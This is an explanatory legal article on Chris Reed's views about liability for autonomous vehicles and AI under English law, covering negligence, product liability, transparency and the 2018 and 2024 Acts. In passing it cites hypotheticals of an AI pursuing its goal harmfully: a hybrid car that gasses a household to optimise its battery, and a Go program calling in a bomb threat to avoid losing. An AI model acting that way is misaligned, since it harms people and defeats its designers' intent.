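# Chris Reed on liability for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous systems

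## Who is Chris Reed, and what liability question does he ask?

Chris Reed, a law professor in London, has written since 2016 about liability for autonomous systems, which concerns who must pay when a machine injures someone or damages something while acting without moment-to-moment human control. Self-driving cars are the best-known example, but the same question arises with software that diagnoses illness or a door lock that recognises faces. He thinks existing law can deal with most such cases, and that legislators should add new rules only where it clearly falls short.

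Reed is Professor of Electronic Commerce Law and has worked at the Centre for Commercial Law Studies since 1987, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor Chris Reed, BA (Keele), LLM (London)*. He makes his argument on liability mainly in two texts. The first is *Responsibility, Autonomy and Accountability*, an October 2016 working paper with Elizabeth Kennedy and Sara Nogueira Silva about legal liability for machine learning (software that works out its own rules from data instead of following a programmer's). He built on it in *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?* (2018), an article for the Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A. He has since returned to the subject with co-authors from law and computer science, and his list of works includes a Journal of Business Law article on "agentic AI", software that plans and carries out tasks by itself.

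Reed's 2018 article discloses that a research donation from Microsoft to the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre funded it. Microsoft develops AI and has a commercial interest in how governments regulate it. This does not make Reed's reasoning wrong, but it is relevant because the article advises governments not to hurry.

### Why a person has to answer

Courts can only make legal persons pay. A legal person is a human being or a body such as a company, which can own money, owe duties and be sued. A car is not a legal person, and neither is the software that steers it. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* applies the same rule to AI agents, which have no legal personality despite how much they can do unaided.

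Reed builds on this in the 2016 paper. *Black is the new orange* (Padovan, Martins and Reed, 2022) quotes its statement that, once some activity or piece of property has caused a loss, the function of the law is "to allocate responsibility for that causal element to ...". A court assesses whether that person is liable only after this step, and the answer depends on the kind of responsibility. English law has long treated animals this way. A tiger cannot owe anyone a duty, so its keeper is responsible if it mauls someone.

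Reed asks who should answer for a machine's decision, and on what ground. The first part is easy with an ordinary car, because the driver made the decision that led to the crash. Without a driver, the nearest human decision may be one that an engineer made years earlier, when nobody had the situation in mind. Reed accepts that handing human decisions over to AI will create new risks with unforeseeable consequences. The worry is that some victims will then fall into a liability gap, where they suffer harm but existing rules require no one to compensate them.

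Scholars disagree about how wide that gap is. Padovan and colleagues report that some scholars, in a 2018 House of Lords report on AI in the UK, thought the traditional rules were no longer adequate and needed more than amendment. Other researchers expected established tort law (the law of civil wrongs) to be adequate. Reed is much closer to the second group. He thinks current law can usually work if the makers of AI can explain how it reached its decisions, and he opposes a general system of AI regulation as premature. Whether he is right depends on what the existing rules require a victim to prove.

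### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care towards a person they owed care to. Claims after road accidents in England are usually based on negligence, which the claimant (the person who sues) has to prove in steps.

There must first be a duty of care. This is rarely disputed on the road, since every driver owes one to other road users, including pedestrians.

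The claimant must then show a breach of that duty, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken. A bad result does not prove a breach by itself. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, give the example of a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient. Some diagnoses will be wrong even when the doctor has met every professional standard, so a court looks at what information she took into account, what she ignored, and how she reasoned to her diagnosis. On their analysis, a court that asks a person what happened and why mostly wants to know whether that person behaved as he or she should have, even though the questions sound factual.

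The next element is causation, and the ordinary test is whether the damage would have happened "but for" the breach. Suppose a driver is speeding, and a pedestrian steps out so late that a driver at the legal limit would have hit him just as hard. The speeding is a breach but did not cause the injury. The test can fail when several acts combine to cause the damage, and a court may then ask instead whether the defendant's conduct made a material contribution to it. Padovan and colleagues expect this to matter a good deal with AI, where several people's acts usually contribute to one result.

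Last, the damage must be of a kind that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, though its extent need not be foreseeable. A driver who carelessly knocks down someone with brittle bones is liable for every fracture, including those that a sturdier person would have escaped. There must also be no outside event that breaks the chain between the carelessness and the injury. Foreseeability also matters earlier, when deciding whether there was a breach, because nobody can reasonably guard against a danger that nobody could have anticipated. Padovan and colleagues summarise the English position as "no foreseeable risk, no liability".

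They apply these steps to a traffic accident. A car driven by software is on a two-lane road. A human driver coming the other way veers into its lane to see how it will react, intending to swerve out again. The car swerves to avoid him and hits an innocent third party. Padovan and colleagues conclude that the human driver is liable. He had a duty to stay in his lane and broke it, he could foresee an accident, and the third party was hurt as a result. The car's "driver", as they call the software, was not in breach if it had no less dangerous alternative.

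That seems right, but the example is easy because a reckless person can be blamed. The software's "breach" is also only shorthand, since software owes no duties. If the car had swerved when it could safely have braked, the injured person would still have needed to find somebody whose carelessness explained the swerve.

Under strict liability, the claimant does not need to make that search, because liability does not depend on proof that the defendant was careless. England has no general rule of strict liability, only separate categories, such as keeping dangerous wild animals. A claimant has to show that the case falls into one of them and that the loss was not too remote. Ordinary driving is dangerous, but it is not one of these categories.

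Product liability does bear directly on machines. It is a producer's liability for harm caused by a defective product, and in the UK the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes it strict. Padovan and colleagues give the example of a door lock with built-in face recognition that mistakes a burglar for the owner and opens. The burglar steals what he can and sets the house on fire. They consider the defect evident and think an English court would not usually need to know why the lock failed or whether the maker could have prevented it, because it is enough that the product did not work as it should.

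This makes the claim sound simpler than it is. Under the 1987 Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and people may not be entitled to expect a lock that never makes a mistake. The claimant also has to prove that the defect caused the damage, a requirement that Padovan and colleagues treat as a feature of Brazilian law and leave out of their account of the English rules. Producers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have let them discover the defect. So a victim who relies on product liability doesn't have to argue about carelessness, but may still need to find out a fair amount about how the machine works.

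The Road Traffic Act 1988 requires anyone who uses a vehicle on the road to have insurance against liability for injuring other people. A careless driver's insurer therefore normally pays the victim, and the driver's own wealth hardly matters. But if the victim cannot show that the driver was at fault, the driver owes nothing, and under the ordinary rule neither does the insurer. This arrangement works well for millions of human drivers, but it has an obvious weakness when a car has no driver.

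### Driver assistance is not self-driving

Much of what people call self-driving still has a driver in the legal sense. Engineers grade automation by levels. At Level 0, according to the article *Autonomous vehicles*, the car can warn about speed or lane position but cannot control speed or steering. At Level 1 it can manage a task such as parallel parking or keeping its distance in traffic, under the driver's close supervision. At Level 2 it combines such functions and can drive steadily on a clearly defined route. All three levels only assist the driver, who must keep watching the road. A driver who stops watching and hits somebody has been careless in the same way as an inattentive driver of an ordinary car.

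In self-driving, by contrast, nobody has to watch. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. UK law uses "automated vehicle" for a vehicle that the authorities have recognised as able to drive itself. Reed's term, "autonomous vehicle", is looser, and the difference sometimes matters when reading him. For instance, Reed and colleagues discuss a 2016 Tesla crash in the United States, in which the driving technology apparently misidentified another vehicle as part of the sky and did not brake. They describe Tesla's cars as having driven themselves. But Tesla told its drivers to stay attentive and ready to take over, so under the Act's test this was driver assistance.

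A 2018 crash in Arizona is closer to a borderline case. An Uber test vehicle had been in autonomous mode for 19 minutes when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. Padovan and colleagues report that the system detected and tracked her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, and by the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late. The software was driving, but Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat, and a court could examine what the operator was doing as the car approached.

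### A car that did not stop

A car driving itself along an English street hits and injures a pedestrian. The occupant had no duty to watch the road. At first, no one can say why the car failed to stop.

The pedestrian has several people to consider suing. The occupant is the obvious one, but it is hard to say what he or she did wrong. The owner, who may be someone else, could be sued if poor maintenance or a missed software update contributed to the accident. The manufacturer put the car on the market and is the natural target of a product liability claim. The driving software may come from a separate developer, with which the pedestrian has had no dealings. The insurer had no part in the accident and ordinarily pays only if someone it insures is liable, but for automated vehicles Parliament has made it directly liable to the victim.

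English law does not specify one of these in advance. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, consulted on a draft statement of how the law applies to harm from AI. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI*, a range of actors may owe a duty of care, and how far up or down the supply chain the duty reaches will depend heavily on the facts.

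The most important fact, why the car did not stop, is missing from the case. Padovan and colleagues list what an investigator of the Arizona crash would want to know beyond the finding that the system failed: whether the street lighting was at fault, whether a car with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would have had the same problem, whether someone had hacked the car, and whether the software was unable to recognise a pedestrian next to a bicycle. In the English case, each answer would lead to a different defendant. If the lighting was bad, the pedestrian would claim against whoever maintains the street. If the car lacked a sensor it needed, the claim would be against the manufacturer for its design, and if the software could not recognise people with bicycles, against the developer for how it trained and tested the software. If someone hacked the car, the claim may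 depend on how well the manufacturer or the developer had secured it.

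## Can negligence law deal with a machine that no one controlled or could predict?

The injured pedestrian may first think of suing the car's occupant, who is easy to identify. But the occupant is hard to blame, because they did not steer or brake and had no duty to watch the road. Selbst (2020) points out in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that no theory of negligence makes people liable for harm they could not have prevented by taking more care.

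There are exceptions. Some Tesla owners have been able to choose how far their car may depart from the speed limit and how abruptly it changes lanes, with "Mad Max" as the most extreme setting. An occupant who chooses such a setting has added to the danger. The position is also less clear in a Level 3 car, which drives itself but requires a person to take over when alerted. Selbst reports that people are bad at monitoring a car they are not driving and suddenly taking control. A court could require extraordinary alertness from anyone who uses such a car, or it could accept that a reasonable person has the same limits as an average one.

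Suppose instead that the car was a taxi. If the taxi firm had employed a careless human driver, it would have had to pay, because employers are strictly liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work (vicarious liability). In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) explain that vicarious liability does not apply when software replaces the driver, because software cannot commit a legal wrong. The firm must probably still take reasonable care in choosing, maintaining and monitoring the system, but Burton and colleagues expect that a firm which follows the manufacturer's guidance will rarely be at fault.

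### Control over the risk

An automated car may still be under someone's control in the legal sense. In *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*, Soh (2021) argues that engineers and courts mean different things by control. For an engineer, someone controls a car if their inputs determine its speed and direction. Courts in tort cases have focused more on who could determine the risk of harm.

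One of Soh's examples is the Australian case *Perre v Apand*, in which a company supplied a farm with diseased seed potatoes for an experiment. Neighbouring growers lost money because Western Australia banned imports of potatoes grown near an infected farm. The company had not planted the seed or made the import rule, but the High Court of Australia held that it owed the neighbours a duty of care, and stressed that the company had controlled the experiment and its location. In the English case *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council*, the court held a council vicariously liable for abuse by foster parents. The council did not run their household from day to day, but it had powers to approve, inspect, supervise and remove them.

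By this standard, several companies controlled the car that hit the pedestrian. The developer decided how much to train the software, how strictly to test it and whether to release it. The manufacturer was responsible for risks from the hardware, such as the brakes and sensors. If the car belonged to a fleet, its operator could monitor it remotely and could have put a safety driver on board.

This helps Reed, whose approach depends on finding a person to whom existing law can allocate responsibility. It also fits the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view, reported in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, that English common law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. But Soh mainly establishes that these companies owed the pedestrian a duty of care. He accepts that it is still hard to say what a reasonable manufacturer or developer would have done. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should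 Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, also thinks that people can keep agency over AI, and sees the main challenge as the number of people whose conduct lies between a decision and the eventual harm.

### Foreseeing the accident without foreseeing the error

The developer may reply that nobody could have predicted this particular mistake, and may well be right. No engineer could list in advance the kind of errors that Burton and colleagues describe. In their example, image-recognition software might give an 83% probability that an object in one video frame is a pedestrian, then give a 26% probability of a human being and 67% of a road sign in the next frame, even though a person could not tell the two frames apart.

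A claimant doesn't need that much, however, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about. Selbst illustrates the difference with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves was so strange that an expert thought it had to be a mistake. Nobody had foreseen the move, but it was still a move in Go. Calling in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been unpredictable in a quite different sense.

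Driving software that misreads a street and hits someone is an example of the first kind of surprise. Selbst illustrates the second with a thought experiment from the law professor Ryan Calo. A hybrid car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage and kills the household with carbon monoxide. Its designers could plausibly say they had expected crashes but never poisoning. Selbst considers this unrealistic for a car programmed only to drive, but he accepts that the problem could become serious with more autonomous systems that have many uses.

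Soh reaches the same conclusion about manufacturers, with real accidents in mind. According to the complaint in a California lawsuit, a Tesla on Autopilot was following another vehicle in Japan when it moved aside to avoid a group of motorcyclists. The Tesla then accelerated from about 15 to 38 km/h, drove into the group and killed someone. Autopilot was driver assistance rather than self-driving, but the point about foreseeability is the same. To owe a duty, Tesla had to foresee only that people could be hurt if it built the system carelessly, not that particular sequence of events. Soh adds that a maker who knows its software is not fully predictable has even more reason to expect that carelessness will injure someone.

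That seems right, and it means a car maker has a weaker defence that the harm was unforeseeable than talk of unpredictable AI suggests. The pedestrian will find it harder to prove what the maker did wrong than to prove that the harm was foreseeable.

### What did the maker do wrong?

If the car was built as designed, the pedestrian has to challenge the design. Burton and colleagues say that she must also show that the maker ought to have foreseen the risk when the car left its control, for example because its testing was inadequate. The maker can respond that it complied with official minimum standards, which is generally evidence of reasonable care. It can also admit that it knew of the risk but argue that the car was as safe as it could be at reasonable cost, and that its benefits justified the remaining danger. If the software became dangerous only through what it learned after the sale,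 the maker is not negligent unless it had reason to expect this. It may still have a duty to recall a product that turns out to be particularly dangerous.

The maker will probably also point to its safety record. Reed and colleagues imagine an autonomous vehicle that has 80% fewer accidents per 10,000 kilometres than human drivers do on average. They note that a court could learn little or nothing from this figure about how the system reached a decision in an individual case, and that a vehicle with fewer accidents might still have more fatal ones. It is also unclear what a court should compare the software with, since it may make mistakes that no human driver would make and still crash less often. Reed and colleagues expect that courts could work out suitable standards over several hundred cases, though they admit that people may not want to live with the uncertainty in the meantime. Selbst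 is less confident, because corporate secrecy and the speed of AI development may keep standards from forming quickly enough.

Causation is no easier to prove. As Soh describes it, driving software typically interprets data from the sensors, decides what the car should do, and then operates the steering and brakes. Programmers write some of the rules by hand, such as setting the speed to zero when there is a pedestrian in the lane, while other parts learn from data. An error in interpreting the sensor data can grow as later stages rely on it. The pedestrian must find the error and then show that more care would have prevented it. If the developer tested too little, for example, the pedestrian must show that more testing would have exposed the fault. Soh concedes that there is no easy answer when the software is opaque. He suggests that courts could ask whether each careless company materially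 contributed to the harm or the risk, and divide the damages between them. But the pedestrian would still have to prove that the companies were careless.

Soh makes a more promising suggestion, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the accident. It has three conditions: nobody can explain what happened, such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence, and the cause was under the defendant's exclusive control. A self-driving car that runs into a pedestrian for no apparent reason seems a good candidate for the rule. Soh thinks a maker would struggle to deny the second condition, because doing so would come close to admitting that its cars are hazardous even when carefully made.

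This has two difficulties. A maker might willingly make that admission, because it is not negligent if a danger remains after it has taken all reasonable care. Exclusive control is also harder to show because, on Soh's own account, manufacturers, developers, operators and users share control. He argues that the maker or developer has exclusive control if nobody has modified the software or maintained it badly, but if the maker and developer are separate companies, each can blame the other. The rule would help most against a single company that builds the car, writes its software and runs the fleet.

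### Reed's answer is to explain the decision

Much of the pedestrian's trouble comes from lacking information that Reed thinks AI producers should supply. He distinguishes ex post transparency, the ability to explain a decision after the system has made it, from ex ante transparency, the ability to explain, before anyone uses the system, how it will make decisions.

He considers the first sufficient if the main goal is to compensate victims. A court hearing the pedestrian's claim has to examine one decision in one set of circumstances. Investigators can often reconstruct that decision from the technology's operations, and they do not need to know how the car would behave on every other street.

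Ex ante transparency requires much more, and some kinds of AI may be unable to provide it. Reed and colleagues compare rule-based systems with neural networks. A rule-based system reaches each decision through a tree of if-then rules, and an expert can trace the path it took. If a machine generated the rules, though, they may be too numerous and strange for anyone to understand fully. A neural network learns to match patterns from a large set of examples, so it has no such path to trace. Even if someone extracted rules from it, they might only describe the colour values of particular pixels. A law that required an explanation in advance could therefore keep neural networks out of some uses. Reed would accept this restriction only where AI puts fundamental rights at risk, or where society needs reassurance that a technology is safe.

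One of his examples comes from the 1990s, when American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that hospitals had been sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The rule described the records correctly, but a hospital that followed it would have sent home people who needed urgent care. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate overall, but nobody could read what it had learned, so the researchers decided not to risk using it on patients.

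If a hospital had used the network anyway and an asthmatic patient had died at home, an expert could have entered the patient's details twice, with and without the asthma, and compared the predictions. If the predicted risk was higher without the asthma, the family would have had good evidence of what went wrong. This is ex post transparency, and it might have been enough for their claim. But it would have come too late to help the patient, or other asthmatics whom the hospital sent home before anyone ran the test.

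The example also raises a problem for Reed's exceptions. If a risk to life counts as a risk to fundamental rights, the hospital's model needs ex ante transparency, but so does almost any machine that can kill someone, including a car. If it does not count, the law could require more transparency for software that screens job applicants than for software that decides which pneumonia patients go home. The need for public reassurance could justify requiring transparency for the hospital's model anyway, but that need depends on how worried people are, which is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is.

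Reed's other example is FLARM, a collision-warning system for light aircraft. Each unit broadcasts its aircraft's position and expected path by radio, receives the same information from others nearby, and warns the pilot if two paths come too close. FLARM is proprietary, so outsiders may be unable to see how it decides when to give a warning, even if its maker understands this. After a collision, a court can overcome that secrecy by ordering the company to disclose relevant documents for an expert to study. Disclosure does not work for a neural network whose own developers cannot say why it reached a decision, because there may be no document that contains the answer.

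### Replaying the crash

For systems of that kind, Reed suggests replaying the logged inputs for an expert witness. In the pedestrian's case, the expert would feed the recorded sensor data into the same version of the software and see whether the car again failed to brake. The expert could then change one thing at a time. If the software recognised the pedestrian in a brighter image, poor lighting would be a likely cause. If it still missed her in perfect light, the expert would look for another cause. Soh likewise notes that people can learn about an opaque algorithm by testing how it responds to different inputs.

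This is a good idea, and in one way it gives a court more than a human driver could, because a driver cannot repeat the same two seconds a hundred times with small variations. But it only works under certain conditions.

Some driving software is partly random, so the same inputs may produce different outputs. If the car brakes in 990 of 1,000 replays, the expert learns that the failure was rare, but not necessarily why it happened. A log that also recorded the random values used on the day would solve this problem.

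If a company has updated its software since the accident, the expert can test the version that was running only if the company kept it. If the system goes on learning while in use, the company would need a copy of its exact state at the time of the accident.

Missing logs are worse, because investigators have to reconstruct what the car's sensors detected, perhaps from street cameras and measurements at the scene. Even a close reconstruction may not reproduce the error if software can classify two images differently when they look identical to a person, as in the example of the two video frames.

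Even a complete log records only what the sensors detected as the car moved towards the pedestrian without stopping. If the expert tests corrected software that brakes earlier, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the car would have detected, and she has to rely on a simulation. This matters for causation because the court has to decide what would have happened if the developer had been more careful.

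The expert must then explain her findings to a judge. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that only a few highly qualified people may fully understand explanations given after the event, and that a system can remain a black box to a user even when another developer understands it. They point out that courts are used to explanations in story form, which AI could not provide when they wrote in 2021. They want technologists to find better ways of telling such stories, and lawyers to accept unfamiliar ones. This is more demanding than the 2018 article's request for sufficient transparency.

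Padovan and colleagues are more optimistic. They want courts to use explainable AI, a set of techniques for showing which inputs most affected a decision, as a forensic tool. They also argue that these techniques have made foreseeable many acts of AI systems that once seemed inexplicable. But an explanation found after a crash does not prove that the developer could have found it before. The pedestrian would have to show that a reasonable developer would have used the technique before releasing the car. Selbst adds that such explanations help people spot errors only when the errors make sense to human intuition, and nobody can know beforehand whether they will.

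### When the explanation shows that nobody was careless

Reed hopes that complete logs and a successful replay will let an expert explain exactly why the car did not stop. Even then, the explanation may show that everyone involved took reasonable care.

Selbst's main argument is about people who use AI to help them make decisions, such as doctors. He thinks driving is an unusually easy case, because the software is meant to do something that people can already do, and anyone watching can tell that hitting a pedestrian is an error. Medical software is often used to find patterns that no doctor could find. When it produces a surprising recommendation, the doctor may have no way of telling whether the recommendation reflects something she missed or is a mistake. If using the software was reasonable, Selbst thinks she must be liable either for all its errors, which would be strict liability,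 or for none of them. He expects courts to prefer no liability, so injured patients would regularly lose.

Ex post transparency cannot solve this, because the court must judge the doctor by what she could have known when she treated the patient, and a later explanation is evidence only about the software. Selbst thinks that negligence law may need, at a minimum, legislation requiring AI to be interpretable and transparent. Reed would require ex ante transparency in far fewer cases. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, similarly distinguishes transparency before deployment from interpretability after it, and uses both to work out when clinicians may, must or must not rely on such a system.

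Selbst accepts that users can adapt to some extent. He cites a study of sepsis-detection software at Duke University's hospitals, where staff developed new expertise and intuitions about the system over time. If doctors learn where a tool tends to go wrong, courts can expect them to be careful there. His objection is therefore a serious problem for Reed's argument about medical software, at least while a tool is new. It is much less of a problem for self-driving cars, because an injured pedestrian would mainly sue someone other than the user.

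Burton and colleagues describe a problem that does affect cars, a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control or understanding to deserve moral blame. They distinguish it from the liability gap. One can exist without the other, since the law can make someone pay without blaming them. Reed's proposal helps a court find out who was at fault. If nobody was, more transparency will only make that clearer, and a negligence claim will fail.

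A taxi firm is liable if its driver injures a pedestrian through a moment of carelessness, but if software injures her with the same manoeuvre, she may have no claim against the firm and only a difficult one against the manufacturer. Burton and colleagues object that this rewards firms for replacing employees with machines even where the machines are more dangerous. They propose a statutory form of vicarious liability, which would treat the system as if it were a person solely to make its user liable. Courts would still have to decide what counts as bad driving by software, but they could start by asking whether a human driver who did the same thing would have been negligent.

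Reed's position allows for a change like this, since he supports new rules where current law clearly cannot deal with a risk. Burton and colleagues show that better explanations will not always be enough, because some victims need a rule that does not depend on fault. Parliament has already provided such a rule for automated vehicles by making the insurer directly liable.

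## Why are autonomous vehicles a special case, and how does UK law pay their victims?

Reed makes an exception for autonomous vehicles. In his 2018 article, he calls responsibility for them "clearly problematic" and says he thinks that uncertainty about liability may slow their adoption. According to UK Parliament's *AI oral evidence volume*, he told a House of Lords committee on AI in October 2017 that existing law would always produce an answer, because a court will find somebody liable or not liable. But he worried that a crash victim might need to know how the software worked, and that the only people who could tell her might be its designers in another country. He expected the litigation to be "horribly expensive, slow, and very difficult".

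Another witness, the law professor Karen Yeung, saw a more basic problem. She argued that if a developer cannot reasonably foresee what a system will decide, the chain of causation breaks and the victim gets nothing. For cars, Reed's diagnosis seems more accurate, since any developer can foresee that a badly made car may hit someone. Yeung also pointed out that by the time a court finds a solution, somebody has already been hurt, and that industry and the public both benefit from knowing the rules beforehand.

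Reed told the committee that a few activities are possible only if they are regulated in advance, and self-driving cars look like one of them. He expected society to allow them only once it was convinced they were safer than human drivers. Even then they would injure some people, who would need compensation. He saw two fairly easy ways to provide it. One was a no-fault injury scheme like New Zealand's. The other was in the Vehicle Technology and Aviation Bill, which would have made insurers pay victims without proof of fault and left them to argue afterwards with anyone else they thought responsible.

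That Bill had lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2017 election, but the government introduced a replacement the day after Reed gave evidence. Clause 2 of the new Bill covered insurers' liability for accidents caused by automated vehicles, according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The Bill was still before Parliament when the Royal Society's journal accepted Reed's article on 29 April 2018, and it became law that July.

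### Fault, defect or insurance

The choice between these schemes affects more than how quickly a victim gets her money.

| | Negligence | Strict producer liability | Direct insurer liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the victim must prove** | Someone was careless, and this caused her injury | The product was defective, and the defect caused her injury | The car caused the accident while driving itself |
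| **Speed of payment** | Slow if the parties dispute how the software worked | Quick only if the defect is obvious | Usually quickest, because nobody has to explain the failure first |
| **Incentive for safety** | Companies take the precautions a court would expect | Producers also try to remove defects that no one could blame them for | Depends on premiums and on insurers' claims against makers |
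| **Who finally pays** | The careless party or its insurer | The producer, which may raise its prices | Policyholders, unless the insurer recovers the money |

Direct insurer liability is clearly best for the victim, but its effect on safety is less certain. Reed thought premiums could help improve safety. He imagined a buyer who refuses a car because it is too expensive to insure, as its software cannot explain a crash afterwards. New Zealand's scheme has less of this effect, because levies and taxes fund it and victims mostly cannot sue for compensation.

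Lord Levene, one of the peers questioning Reed, had chaired the insurance market Lloyd's. Reed suggested to him that insurers should be perfectly happy as long as premiums rose to reflect the risk. At least one insurer, AXA, supported the government's plan in its *Venturer insurance and legal report 2018*, because the plan would spare victims the delay and complexity of claiming against manufacturers.

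### What the insurer owes the pedestrian

Under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer is liable for damage from an accident that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain. The victim does not have to show that anybody was careless or that the car was defective. The car's occupant can also claim for injuries, whereas a driver who carelessly crashes an ordinary car has nobody to sue. Some public bodies do not have to insure their vehicles, in which case the owner is liable.

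Bevan (2018) emphasises in *Driverless vehicles* that victims can use the direct claim only if a minister has listed the vehicle as able to drive itself safely, and only if the vehicle was driving itself at the time. A pedestrian hit by a car with driver assistance still has to sue the driver.

The moment when a person hands over to the car therefore matters. In the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2017), the MP Oliver Letwin asked when strict liability should begin. Section 3 of the Act gives a partial answer. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car start driving itself when this was not appropriate, but the insurer still has to pay an injured pedestrian.

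Section 3 also reduces the payment if the victim's carelessness contributed to the accident or to her injuries (contributory negligence). For example, if the pedestrian's injuries and lost earnings come to £200,000, but the court reduces her damages by 25% because she stepped into the road while looking at her phone, the insurer owes her £150,000.

The insurer might then discover that the car's owner had ignored a software update that would have prevented the accident. Section 4 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* lets insurers exclude liability for accidents caused by unauthorised software changes or missing safety-critical updates, but only for damage suffered by an insured person, such as the owner. The law firm Keoghs's summary of the section in *Driverless Vehicles and Product Liability* makes the exclusion sound broader. The pedestrian still gets her £150,000. The insurer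 can then recover it from the owner, as far as the policy allows, if the missing update directly caused the accident and the owner knew or should have known that the update was safety-critical. This is sensible because a pedestrian cannot check a car's software.

### Fault returns after the victim has been paid

The insurer may be able to recover what it pays. Under section 5, once it has settled the amount it owes, anyone else who was liable to the pedestrian for the accident has the same liability to the insurer. In practice the insurer takes over her claim against the maker, so it has to prove negligence or a defect, with the same difficulties she would have faced. According to Keoghs, it has two years from the settlement to bring the claim.

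If the insurer proves its case, it can recover the £150,000 but not the full £200,000, because the pedestrian's carelessness would have reduced her claim against the maker as well. If the car was not defective and nobody was careless, the insurer recovers nothing and has to cover the loss from premiums. If the pedestrian had accepted £120,000 and the insurer later recovered £150,000 from the maker, the Act would require the insurer to pay her the £30,000 difference.

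So the Act doesn't solve the problems of proof, but it passes them to the insurer, which is better placed to deal with them. An insurer can afford experts and can wait years. It may also have paid for other crashes involving the same model, and a pattern across fifty accidents can reveal a fault that one would not.

Data from the car is still needed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*, the 2018 Act has no provisions on capturing this data or giving anyone access to it, although Germany had already required a "black box" that records whether the human or the system was in control. The government seems to have been reluctant to take a position that international rules might later contradict. Insurance Business' *Who pays when no-one drives?* reports that access remains contentious because companies want to protect their intellectual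 property and trade secrets.

If the data is too hard to get, an insurer may decide that a £150,000 claim is not worth pursuing, and the maker then avoids the direct cost of its mistake. The maker may still lose sales, because insurers can charge more for a model that crashes often even if they don't know why it crashes. But good logs would lower a model's premiums only if insurers expected the logs to help them recover money, so section 5 matters more to Reed's idea than it may first appear.

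### Is the 2018 Act fair, and is it clear?

James Goudkamp, who wrote about the Act in *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thinks Parliament did not consider the alternatives enough. One result is that two people with identical injuries can be treated very differently. In *Mansfield v Weetabix*, a lorry driver with an undiagnosed medical condition crashed into a shop, and the Court of Appeal held that he was not negligent because he did not know his ability to drive was impaired. If a self-driving lorry had crashed into the shop because of a sensor failure that nobody could have prevented, the insurer would probably have had to pay.

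Such cases may be fairly rare. Goudkamp describes the standard of care that courts expect from drivers as close to strict liability, so most people injured by bad driving can already win compensation. This weakens the case for giving victims of automated vehicles a special right. The best justification is that software makes fault much harder to prove, as Reed told the Lords. That is a reason to help victims with proof, but the Act goes further and entitles them to payment even when everyone agrees that nobody was at fault.

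The industry can also object that if an automated vehicle and a human driver create the same risk, it is hard to see why the automated vehicle's insurer should pay for more of the accidents. Higher premiums could discourage people from switching even to a safer technology. But insurers can use premiums and policy conditions to put pressure on manufacturers of unsafe vehicles, so they act partly as regulators.

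In *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, Soyer and Tettenborn propose extending strict liability to personal injury and death caused by AI generally. This would treat someone injured by a medical robot more like someone hit by an automated car. It would not help someone hit by an ordinary driver who was not at fault.

The Act also requires the car to have "caused" the accident, at least in part, but it is unclear what this means when the car drove well. Suppose the pedestrian steps out three metres in front of the car, which brakes as hard as it can and still hits her. If physical causation is enough, the insurer is liable even though a human driver in the same position would owe nothing. If the court asks instead whether the car should have done better, the pedestrian has to argue about how well it drove, which the Act was supposed to make unnecessary.

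Contributory negligence is awkward for a similar reason. A court normally compares the victim's share of responsibility with the defendant's, taking account of how blameworthy each was, but here the defendant is an insurer that did nothing wrong. The Act therefore treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault, which still leaves the court to decide how blameworthy a machine's behaviour is. A judge who thinks software cannot be blamed might reduce the pedestrian's damages by much more than 25%, while one who looks mainly at how dangerous a moving car is might reduce them by less.

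The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered both problems in their joint 2022 report on automated vehicles. They recommended keeping the wording and reviewing it after more experience. That is reasonable when there are hardly any accidents to learn from, and English judges are used to working out what "caused" means. But the first few victims will have to spend time and take legal risks to get the wording clarified, which is the difficulty Yeung had raised.

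The Commissions did recommend that companies keep the data needed for insurance claims for a little over three years, which would help with section 5. The law firm Browne Jacobson explains that they also recommended applying the civil liability rules to any vehicle authorised as having self-driving features while it is using those features.

### What the 2024 Act adds

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed many of the Commissions' recommendations. It mainly covers how to make automated vehicles safe and who answers to the state for them. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

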